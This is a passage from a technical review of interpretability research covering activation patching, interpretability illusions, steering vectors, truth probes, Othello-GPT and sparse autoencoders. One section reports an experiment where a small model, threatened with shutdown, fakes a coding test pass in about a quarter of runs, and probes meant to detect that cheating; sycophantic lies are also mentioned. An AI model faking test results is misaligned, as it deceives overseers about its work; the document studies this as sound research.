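Even a precise edit may put the model in a state that no input would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r centred at (0,0), with one activation at (r,0) and another at (0,r). Patching the first coordinate of (r,0) into (0,r) gives (r,r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The researchers also measured the effect of three common methods in real networks. In each case, the edited activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other.

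An edit that moves activations away from their normal values is harmless if the change lies in directions that don't affect later layers. But it may also switch on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and that pathway may happen to produce the predicted answer.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network where this happens. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes the output as 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The input reaches the output only through the third value. The first value also equals x but is multiplied by 0, and the second is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

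If we run the network on the input 1 and patch in the activations for the input 5 along the direction (1,1,0)/√2, the hidden values change from (1,0,1) to (3,2,1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The third value, which carries the input to the output, is still 1, even though the patch seems to have overwritten the network's representation of its input. The output changed because patching along this direction uses the first value, which is *disconnected* from the output, to activate the second, which is normally *dormant*. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

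Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off as John is handing something to someone, the model continues with "Mary". It does this using a signal about whether the repeated name was introduced first or second. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this, but they looked for the signal there anyway. They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the desired outputs. For comparison, they also trained a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. The figures below are the percentages by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, so anything above 100% reverses the preference on average.

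| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations there | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 14% |

In the MLP, most of the effect vanished once Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that provably cannot influence the output. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part hardly mattered, though "disconnected" is defined more loosely there, as whatever three attention heads known to be important for the task do not read. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction that worked, and its effect was even stronger. Random weights contain nothing learned about names, so this result is hard to reconcile with the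 idea that the direction reveals something about that MLP.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for it would also reject correct explanations. In the toy network, the third hidden value is the right answer by any standard, but its direction, (0,0,1), also has a component that doesn't affect the output. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shortened vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the full effect.

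The calculation in this example gets the two directions the wrong way round, because the supposedly illusory one keeps 40% of its effect. It also leaves the shortened vector at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching. With rescaling, both directions keep their full effect, because the toy network has a single output, which responds to only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in a real MLP, which has hundreds of such directions.

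Wu and colleagues make stronger points about the experiments. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4% of cases, which they would report as a null result. Patching along the residual-stream direction changed it in about 70% of cases in their replication. They add that a large percentage reduction in preference can mean very little. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it falls by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three components with such an effect could together flip the answer. That is fair, but it means the GPT-2 result shows a misleading partial effect rather than a successful edit with a false explanation.

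The reply is also persuasive about a second experiment, on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained on one pair can succeed just by returning the other fact's answer. They would train on many pairs and test on new ones. This applies the rule about held-out readouts to examples instead of questions. Such tests are more necessary when the method is more flexible. With unrestricted non-linear maps, researchers can align practically any network with any algorithm.

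Part of the remaining dispute is about which units an explanation should use. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden layer would make the illusory direction look like the genuine one. They also concede that the MLP in GPT-2 could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that the patch could be changing one of them. They consider this unlikely, because their argument predicts such directions in almost every MLP that sits between two components exchanging a signal, and it would be odd if all those MLPs took part. The result with random weights seems to me the best reason to agree with them about location, even for someone who dislikes the word "illusion".

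### Would more readouts have exposed it?

In the GPT-2 case, checking more downstream uses probably would not have shown whether the MLP holds the position of the repeated name. The patched MLP writes along roughly the same residual-stream direction that later attention heads read to get that position, so anything downstream that uses the position would tend to shift as predicted. This agreement would be good evidence for a shared variable in the residual stream but no evidence that the MLP holds it. To find out whether it does, Makelov and colleagues had to split the patched direction into its parts.

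Testing more readouts should work better for factual edits. If a patch only activates a route to the word "Rome", the model may still place the Eiffel Tower in France or give French as the local language. Makelov and colleagues did not run such tests, though they say that a fact edit should ideally be checked against other facts that ought to change with it. Extra readouts can expose a fault only if the fault affects them differently, and readouts that branch off after the fault all inherit it.

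In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted unnatural pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-7B, to study how to detect such pathways. These added computations were inactive on every test prompt and could activate only when an edit pushed the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen then switched the planted pathway off to see whether a successful edit had depended on it.

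On a task about "he" and "she", Liu and Chen found that an edited activation's distance from the nearest natural one was a poor warning sign that the edit had worked for the wrong reason. They scored each warning sign by how often it ranked an edit that worked through the planted pathway above one that worked properly, so guessing would score 0.5. Distance scored 0.21 to 0.46, which means that edits that worked through the planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations.

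Their own test holds every neuron downstream of the edit within the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the model's decision survives. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the score on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70, and a refined version helped in only some of those cases.

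Optimised edits were especially prone to the problem. On the pronoun task, when distributed alignment search ran on models whose planted pathways drove neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. Liu and Chen had designed many of the pathways to favour the expected answer, so these figures show that optimisation will use such a pathway if one exists, but not that such pathways are common in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the search's successes on a grammar task looked suspicious when it was barred from the directions known to carry the signal. These results are reassuring for ordinary edits, but the test can miss pathways that keep every neuron in range.

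### Different vectors, same behaviour

A related worry is that the direction researchers find may be one of many that would have done equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this. Let J be the matrix of gradients of all the logits with respect to the activation, so that steering with a small vector v changes the logits by about Jv. If some other vector v_0 satisfies Jv_0 = 0, then

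J(v + v_0) = Jv,

and the two steering vectors v and v + v_0 have the same effect although they point in different directions. Whenever such a v_0 exists, so do infinitely many equivalent vectors.

In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with steering vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment, adding a random perpendicular vector changed the scores that trait classifiers gave the outputs by about 0.12 standard deviations on average, which is negligible by the usual convention. Two methods of extracting a sentiment vector for Llama gave partly opposed directions, with a cosine of −0.54, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The difference would also be this small if neither vector had much influence on sentiment at the strength used.

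Steering vectors that score alike on a classifier for one trait can still affect the model's full output differently. When Venkatesh and Kurapath compared all the logits, adding a perpendicular vector of matching length to the steering vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as the original steering had. They emphasise that this was less than the distance between the outputs for the steering vector and for a random one. Even so, a difference this large means the vectors are not equivalent, and a wider set of readouts could distinguish them.

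The proof has a similar gap. J depends on the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may still affect another. Two steering vectors are therefore equivalent in general only if their difference has no effect on any prompt. Each new kind of readout can rule out more candidates. Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no direction that all the later components ignore.

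Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that behaviour alone cannot justify the claim that a particular vector represents a concept. This seems right for the exact vector. But two vectors that differ only by something the model ignores have the same effect on every readout, so they provide the same evidence, if any, for a shared variable.

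## Probes: reading a concept in one setting and testing it in others

A linear probe uses a vector w to classify a statement as true when w·h is above some threshold, where h is the model's activation for that statement. Suppose researchers train a probe on true and false statements about cities, then test it on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. If the probe also works there, true and false statements differ along w in the same way for both subjects. This rules out the possibility that w tracks only something specific to cities, such as the difference between Asian and European place names.

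Even if a probe transfers between subjects, its direction w may represent some other property that true statements on both subjects share. For example, they tend to be more probable as text than false ones, so w may represent probability. Probing also changes nothing in the model, so even perfect transfer doesn't show that any later layer uses w.

Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but with the labels reversed, so it reliably detects something other than truth.

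### Marks and Tegmark's truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with versions containing "not", "and" or "or". Patching activations between true and false statements suggested that the models stored a statement's truth at its last word and full stop, so Marks and Tegmark probed there.

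In the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words. This transfer is impressive because the two kinds of statement differ in both subject and template.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probability of the text could explain their results. In the 70B model, truth and probability correlated at 0.95 for statements about Spanish words, but at −0.89 for the negated versions. Likely text can be false when a statement is negated. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation was negative. The truth probes must therefore have used more than probability.

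We also have reason to expect such a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so telling true from false helps to predict the text that follows. The network first memorised individual facts, and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line.

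### Transfer across logical forms and tasks

Results from 2025 seem to conflict. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. They conclude that earlier failures were due to weaker models, not bad probes. However, they set a low standard for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

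Their other tests are more convincing. Probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights scored only 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on exam questions and trivia. The model's trivia answers were right 55% of the time. One probe accepted 80% of these answers, and 64% of those were right, which implies that only about 20% of the rejected answers were right.

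Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested three models of up to 8 billion parameters on seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes trained to predict whether the model's answer was correct transferred between sets that test recall of facts, but mostly failed to transfer elsewhere. Probes trained on six sets also performed much worse when tested on the seventh.

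The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because both found transfer within factual recall. But Bao and colleagues trained probes on whether statements the model reads are true, while Azizian and colleagues trained them on whether answers the model writes are correct. Activations after a wrong answer may reflect the difficulty of the question, and a hard sum could be difficult in a different way from an obscure fact. Failed transfer between arithmetic and trivia is therefore only weak evidence against a shared representation of whether a statement is true.

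"Orthogonal" is also too strong a word. Azizian and colleagues use it for cosines below 0.5, but two random vectors in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model would typically have a cosine of about 0.017. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found lower cosines, none above 0.31, between correctness directions for three tasks in five models, but even a cosine of 0.1 is several times the typical value for random vectors.

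Two probes can have a low cosine similarity and still give the same outputs. Suppose every activation in a model has the form (x, 0). The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, yet both return x for every input. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Similarity measured this way explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

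### Layers, difficulty and ceilings

A probe's results can depend on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of that kind, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. A probe that detects whether a city and a country are associated would produce this pattern, since the association makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds of statement.

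*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar dependence on layer for a probe that reads the direction of cause and effect. Its accuracy on a second dataset was 84% to 91% at layer 24, but 51% to 61% at layer 16.

Poulis and colleagues found some surprisingly broad transfer. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities. Transfer was much weaker for counting. A probe trained on statements that "exactly 2" of two listed cities are in some country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information that the first probe did not pick up.

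This comparison with a probe trained on the new task matters because a probe can also score badly when there is less information to find. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) simulated data for which the best possible score can be calculated. When the data shifted, the highest R² that any probe could reach fell from 0.82 to 0.47. A probe whose R² dropped from 0.80 to 0.45 would appear to have failed, although it would still be close to the maximum.

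### One probe for every domain

Another way to get a general probe is to train it on every domain at once. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics in Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among those domains, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the domains, including sycophancy, did well on all of them.

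A probe that works in several domains may bundle separate variables instead of detecting a shared one. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes factual truth and is zero in conversations about the user's opinion, while the second encodes sycophancy and is zero for plain facts. The probe (1, 1) adds the two coordinates, so it works in both domains even though they share no variable. Azizian and colleagues found some evidence of bundling when the sum of separately trained probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven question sets.

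Bundling could also explain why steering along the general truth direction made performance slightly worse, lowering the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong one's by about 7% on average. Steering along a sycophancy direction did more harm, so the truth direction might have helped without its sycophancy component. The result therefore doesn't rule out a shared truth variable.

### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

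Probes are much stronger evidence when researchers use them to edit a model's activations and then measure something the probes were not trained on. The classic example is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or a board. Probes could still read the contents of the squares from its activations. The researchers then used the probes to change the activations as if a disc had been different, and checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the new board.

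In Othello, a player must trap a line of the opponent's discs between a new disc and one of their own already on the board. At the start, White has discs on D4 and E5 and Black has discs on D5 and E4, so Black can play C4, D3, E6 or F5. If the disc on D4 were black instead, C4 and D3 would become illegal, F6 would become legal, and E6 and F5 would stay legal. Changing one square therefore lets us predict which three moves should change and which two should not. No real game contains this altered position, so a network could not have memorised its legal moves.

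*Emergent World Representations* reports that such edits could control the network's moves in certain situations. This is good evidence for an internal board because the edits targeted the probe's reading of a square rather than the moves, so the moves are held-out readouts. But the moves are all outputs of one task, so they test whether many moves depend on the same board, not whether different tasks do.

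The original researchers found that non-linear probes read the board better than linear ones, which suggested that the network did not represent the state of each square as a direction. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) revised this conclusion by showing that linear probes worked well when they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

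Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour is the product mp, with 1 for black. No weighted sum of m and p can separate the colours, because the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have the same average as the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The network represented the board linearly, but researchers had labelled the squares by colour instead of by "mine" and "yours".

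If the representation is linear, researchers can flip a disc by adding a vector, as Nanda and colleagues did. This makes the separate-parts explanation less plausible, because a fixed bundle of pushes towards particular moves would promote the same moves in every game, while flipping D4 should change different moves depending on the other discs.

### Accurate probes that steer badly

Good probes do not always make good edits. Marks and Tegmark added their truth directions to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, then measured how far the model moved towards answering "TRUE". A score of 1 means that it treated false statements like true ones, and 0 means no effect. These are the results for LLaMA-2-13B:

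| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 |

One method, logistic regression, chooses the direction that best separates the examples. The other subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Truth probes from both methods were about equally accurate on the Spanish words, but edits made with them had very different effects. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made probes more accurate on the Spanish words but weakened the edits. In the 70B model, the gap between the methods was much smaller in most cases.

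The best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation is (t + 2n, n), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is an unrelated quantity that averages zero. The probe (1, −2) recovers t exactly because it cancels n. To raise the probe's reading from −1 to 1 by moving along its own direction, we add (0.4, −0.8). If later layers use only the first coordinate, this changes their input by 0.4, whereas adding the difference of means, (2, 0), changes it by the full 2.

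The 2026 forum post *Emotion steering moves cheat* describes a more extreme case. The experimenter told Gemma-2-2B that it had failed a coding test seven times and would be shut down if it failed again. The model could try honestly or fake a pass, and it cheated in 26% of runs. A linear probe on the activations during its responses separated cheating responses from honest ones. On average, subtracting the probe's direction at every token left the cheating rate about the same according to one AI judge and lowered it by 9 percentage points according to another, mostly because of one condition. The behaviour could change, since steering along emotion directions had produced cheating rates from 4% to 44%.

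One possible explanation is that by the time a model is writing the code for a fake pass, its activations reflect that code, and removing this trace may not remove whatever led to the cheating. The information may also survive in other directions. Still, the evidence is weak, because LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under its rule against LLM-written work, and with 30 to 50 runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a 20-point effect in any one condition.

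A separate set of probes in the same experiment, trained on activations from before the response, shows why transfer tests are needed. Their AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 when training and test data came from the same experimental conditions, but close to chance when a whole condition was held out. They had mostly learned to recognise the conditions, some of which led to more cheating than others.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a similar result for the language model Minerva-7B. A probe separated true from false premises with 77% accuracy, but ablating its direction restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts where the model had given a false one. Ablating the direction for the false word restored the true answer in 11 of them. This second edit suppresses a particular word, so its success is not evidence for a truth variable. But it shows that an edit in those layers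 could change the answer, which makes the failure of the probe's direction more informative.

### Steering without decoding

The last row of Marks and Tegmark's results shows the opposite split. The difference of means for likely and unlikely text was a poor truth probe, but adding it closed 70% of the gap between false and true statements. They suggest this happened because truth and probability are so closely correlated for the Spanish words. If so, the same edit should fail on negated statements, where truth and probability diverge. If researchers tested the edit on only one kind of statement, they could easily mistake an edit to probability for an edit to truth.

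Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for cases where steering worked but decoding failed, and the reverse, across 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf steered the models with *function vectors*, which represent a task rather than an answer. Each vector was a model's average activation after prompts with 15 worked examples, minus its average after prompts with none. Nadaf tested decoding with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final unembedding to activations from earlier layers, and checked whether the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Steering and decoding each counted as successful above 10% accuracy.

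| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding succeeded | 58 | 3 |
| Decoding failed | 10 | 1 |

The most natural explanation for the ten cases is that the two tests measure different things. A function vector can carry an instruction such as "name the capital", while the lens detects the answer, "Paris". When Nadaf applied the unembedding to function vectors, even those that gave over 90% accuracy mostly produced unrelated tokens. Later layers apparently have to carry out the instruction before the lens can detect an answer.

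Differences in scoring may also have contributed. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens never did better than 5.6%. But steering counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token. The lens was also applied to the unsteered model, and its best score came after the last layer, where its output is the model's own next-token prediction. So "not decodable" here largely means that the unsteered model would not have named the capital next.

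Nadaf then trained small non-linear probes, which recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. As a control, Nadaf trained identical probes on shuffled answers. For the colours of objects, the real probes had the right answer in their top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but the control probes did at least as well. There are so few common colours that a probe can score highly without using any information about the object.

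The three cases where decoding worked but steering failed were all in Mistral models, and two came from a task about reversing the sentiment of a sentence, which needed a different decoding test. The logit lens can only read what the model's output layer would read, whereas a trained probe can use anything in the activations that correlates with its labels. So the rarity of such cases doesn't mean that trained probes usually find directions that steer.

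## Steering one direction while the task changes

Researchers usually test a steering direction on the same kind of task they used to build it. If they built it from multiple-choice questions, they measure its effect on more multiple-choice questions, so a large effect could come from the concept or from something about the format. To tell these apart, they can keep the direction, the layer where they add it and the strength the same, and change only the task they use to measure the effect.

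The steering strength α has to stay the same across readouts, because choosing it separately for each one can make unrelated readouts appear to agree. In the linear model, adding αv shifts readout i by α(w_i·v). Suppose w_i·v is 1 for one readout and −0.1 for another that is unrelated to the concept. An experimenter who chose α separately could use 1 for the first and −10 for the second and report a shift of 1 on both. With α fixed at 1, the second readout would shift by −0.1, which is slightly in the wrong direction.

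### New labels for the same answers

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) swapped the letters that stand for the answers, one of the smallest possible changes to a readout. Most of steering's apparent effect on the meaning of the answer disappeared.

The experiment used NormBank, a collection of behaviours in contexts that make them taboo, normal or expected. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. The prompt listed A as taboo, B as normal and C as expected. The direction from "taboo" to "expected" was the model's average activation just before its answer in expected cases, minus the same average in taboo cases. Directions for the other two pairs of labels were computed the same way, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each direction was then added at the same position in new questions.

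If steering now favours "C", the edit may be following the meaning "expected", the letter C, or the bottom row of the list. A prompt that uses X for expected, Y for taboo and Z for normal, listed in the order Z, X, Y, would separate these possibilities. The edit should favour X if it follows the meaning, Z if it follows the letter (Z is the third letter of the new set, as C was of the old one), and Y if it follows the row, since Y is now at the bottom.

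Gao and colleagues first reassigned only the meanings, keeping the letters A, B and C in their rows. The table shows the change in the log-odds of the target option over the source option, minus the change that random directions caused. A value of 4.63 corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 100.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the intended meaning | Shift towards the old letter |
|---|---|---|
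| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| normal, expected, taboo | −0.97 | 3.07 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 0.56 | 3.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 2.18 | 4.13 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 0.02 | 3.19 |

The second and third rows show full rotations, in which every meaning gets a new letter. In these rows, the edit made the intended answer slightly less likely, while the old letter kept about two thirds of its gain.

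Meaning also had some influence. The averages fit a simple sum in which the edit pushes the old letters apart by about 3.6 and the meanings apart by about 1.2, raising the target by half of each amount and lowering the source by the other half. This is a rough reconstruction from the table, not a model that Gao and colleagues propose. With the original labels, the two pushes add up to 4.8. After a rotation, one of the two options being compared always has a letter and a meaning that the edit pushes in opposite directions. The sum then predicts 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.0 for the letter and 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6 for the meaning, close to the measured averages of 3.04 and −0.65. On this estimate, about three quarters of the original success came from the letter.

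Gao and colleagues then combined the six assignments of meanings with three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders. In all four models, the edit's effect followed the identifier more than the row, but it was much weaker for the new identifiers. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 for A/B/C to 0.97 for X/Y/Z and 0.32 for 1/2/3, so most of it was specific to the letters A, B and C. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception because, on average, its answers followed the meaning more than the identifier (2.20 against 1.55).

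They also split the steering direction into two parts. They computed which changes to the activation would most raise one letter's logit over another's, and found that 4 to 16 dimensions covered most of them. The component of the steering direction inside this small subspace had 15.4% of the direction's squared norm but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The remaining 84.6% kept only 1.0% of the letter effect, but it wasn't a clean direction for the meaning either, since it moved the intended answer by less than one percentage point.

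Other datasets gave mixed results. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the effect favoured the letter in three models and the meaning in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect favoured the meaning under all five relabellings.

That last result may have more to do with the layer than with the dataset. On Social Chemistry 101, Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at earlier layers than they had used for NormBank. When they repeated the NormBank test halfway through the models, the meaning effect was also about twice the letter effect, and the letter effect was larger only in later layers. A direction from a late layer probably contains a lot of information about which letter the model is about to produce.

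To fix this, they extracted a direction under each of the six assignments and averaged them. Each meaning takes each letter equally often, so the letter components should mostly cancel. The averaged direction favoured the meaning over the letter in three models, and in Mistral it favoured the letter only slightly. With the original labels, its effect was 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the original direction. But when the models answered with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" instead of letters, its effect was 3.91, compared with 2.85 for the original direction. This was a held-out readout, because none of the six assignments had used those words as answers.

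### New formats for the same relation

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar trade-off between strength and consistency when they changed the whole format of a question. They studied seven relations, such as the one between a word and its antonym, using open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. For each relation, they built two kinds of vector from the outputs of attention heads.

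The first kind is a function vector, which here is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads. (Nadaf used the same name for differences between average activations.) To choose the heads, Opiełka and colleagues take a prompt with antonym pairs such as "hot → cold" and "big → small" and change the first words, which gives "house → cold" and "eagle → small", so the examples no longer indicate that "clean" should be followed by "dirty". They then replace one head's output at a time with its average output on intact prompts, measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises, and keep the few heads with the largest effect.

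A concept vector is also a sum of head outputs, but the heads are chosen by what they represent, without editing anything. The model processes 1,050 prompts, and the similarity between each head's outputs is computed for every pair of prompts. A head ranks highly if its outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a relation, even if the formats differ.

The two searches picked almost entirely different heads. In all four models tested, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the top five heads for function vectors and the top five for concept vectors did not overlap. The two top-20 lists had at most four heads in common.

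Opiełka and colleagues then tested both kinds of vector on an ambiguous prompt. The prompt gives three English antonym pairs, then two translations from English to French, and ends with "salty →". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B assigns a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French word for salty, and 2% to "sweet". Adding an antonym vector should make "sweet" more likely. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, for vectors taken from different prompts.

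| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for sweet, so the function vector from French questions carried both the relation and the language. The function vector from multiple-choice questions mainly carried the format, because answers in that format start with a bracket. All three concept vectors favoured "sweet".

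This test changes where the vector comes from and keeps the readout fixed, but the logic is the same. If the antonym vectors all represented one shared variable, their source should make little difference. Opiełka and colleagues also changed the readout. They gave the model Spanish antonym pairs mixed with translations into English, and added a concept vector from English antonym questions. The vector shifted the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive), though less strongly than in the original test. A vector that only pushed the model towards particular words, even Spanish ones, could not have done this, because the right word depends on the question.

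The strongest edit was therefore not the most consistent. In the "salty" example, the function vector from English questions produced the largest increase. Function vectors generally had larger effects when the source and test formats matched, but their effects often shrank or changed when the formats differed. Concept vectors had smaller effects but changed the model's output distribution in much the same way regardless of their source. A researcher who ranked candidate directions by their effect on the original task would have picked the one that contained more format information, as would someone choosing between Gao and colleagues' two directions.

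The example may be favourable, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the steering strength and the number of heads to maximise the average effect on antonym prompts across all three formats. But they did this for both kinds of vector, and the difference in consistency also appeared with other relations.

A more serious limitation is that adding a concept vector did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. In the ambiguous prompt, the antonym relation was already present and competing with translation, so the vector only had to strengthen it. Concept heads did not restore broken prompts either. When Opiełka and colleagues transplanted head outputs between formats in all six possible combinations, the five most effective heads repeatedly included function heads but never a concept head.

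The vectors that behave most like a shared concept come from heads that the model may not rely on for the task. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads could detect the relation while function heads carry it out, or that concept heads could be part of a backup. The results don't settle this, but they do show that later layers can respond to a concept vector as "antonym" in several settings. They don't show that the model normally uses the vector this way.

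Could the function vectors still share a small antonym component? Suppose each is a common part c plus a format part of its own, with all the parts perpendicular and the format parts of equal length f. The cosine between two of them is then

|c|² / (|c|² + f²).

Opiełka and colleagues found a cosine near zero between open and multiple-choice questions about the same relation, so c would have to be short compared with f. A short component can still matter, as the letter component of Gao and colleagues' direction did. But finding it would require edits along c alone, and the cosine doesn't show which direction c is.

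### One grammatical feature in several languages

The Spanish antonyms changed the language of the answer for one relation. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, asked whether models share grammatical concepts, such as plural or past tense, across many languages. They looked for these concepts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as

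h = b + Σ f_i v_i + ε,

where b is a constant vector, ε is the error, and only a few of the strengths f_i are above zero for any given activation. Researchers call the directions v_i *features*, and hope that each one corresponds to a single concept.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on the middle layer of two models: Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, intended for 23 languages. They then trained a probe for each grammatical concept in each language and identified the 32 features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

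In Llama-3-8B, the probes' average performance fell to 61%, close to chance, when Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so the probes evidently relied on a small set of shared features. But all these readouts are probes, and the model's own later layers might use something else, as the classifier did in Lovering and Pavlick's experiment.

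The translation test is better evidence because the readout is text that the model writes. While Llama-3-8B translated a sentence between English, French, German or Turkish, Brinkmann and colleagues set a single feature to an unusually high or low value. Turning on the "plural" feature, for example, should make the translation plural in whichever language the model is writing. They measured the results in two ways:

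- *Efficacy* is the share of examples where the edit flips the probe's label for the target concept, for example from present to past tense.
- Selectivity, in their sense, is the share where the labels for all the other grammatical concepts stay the same.

For both measures, they gave the finished translation back to the unedited model and applied the probes to that run, so the edit could affect the probes' readings only by changing the words of the translation.

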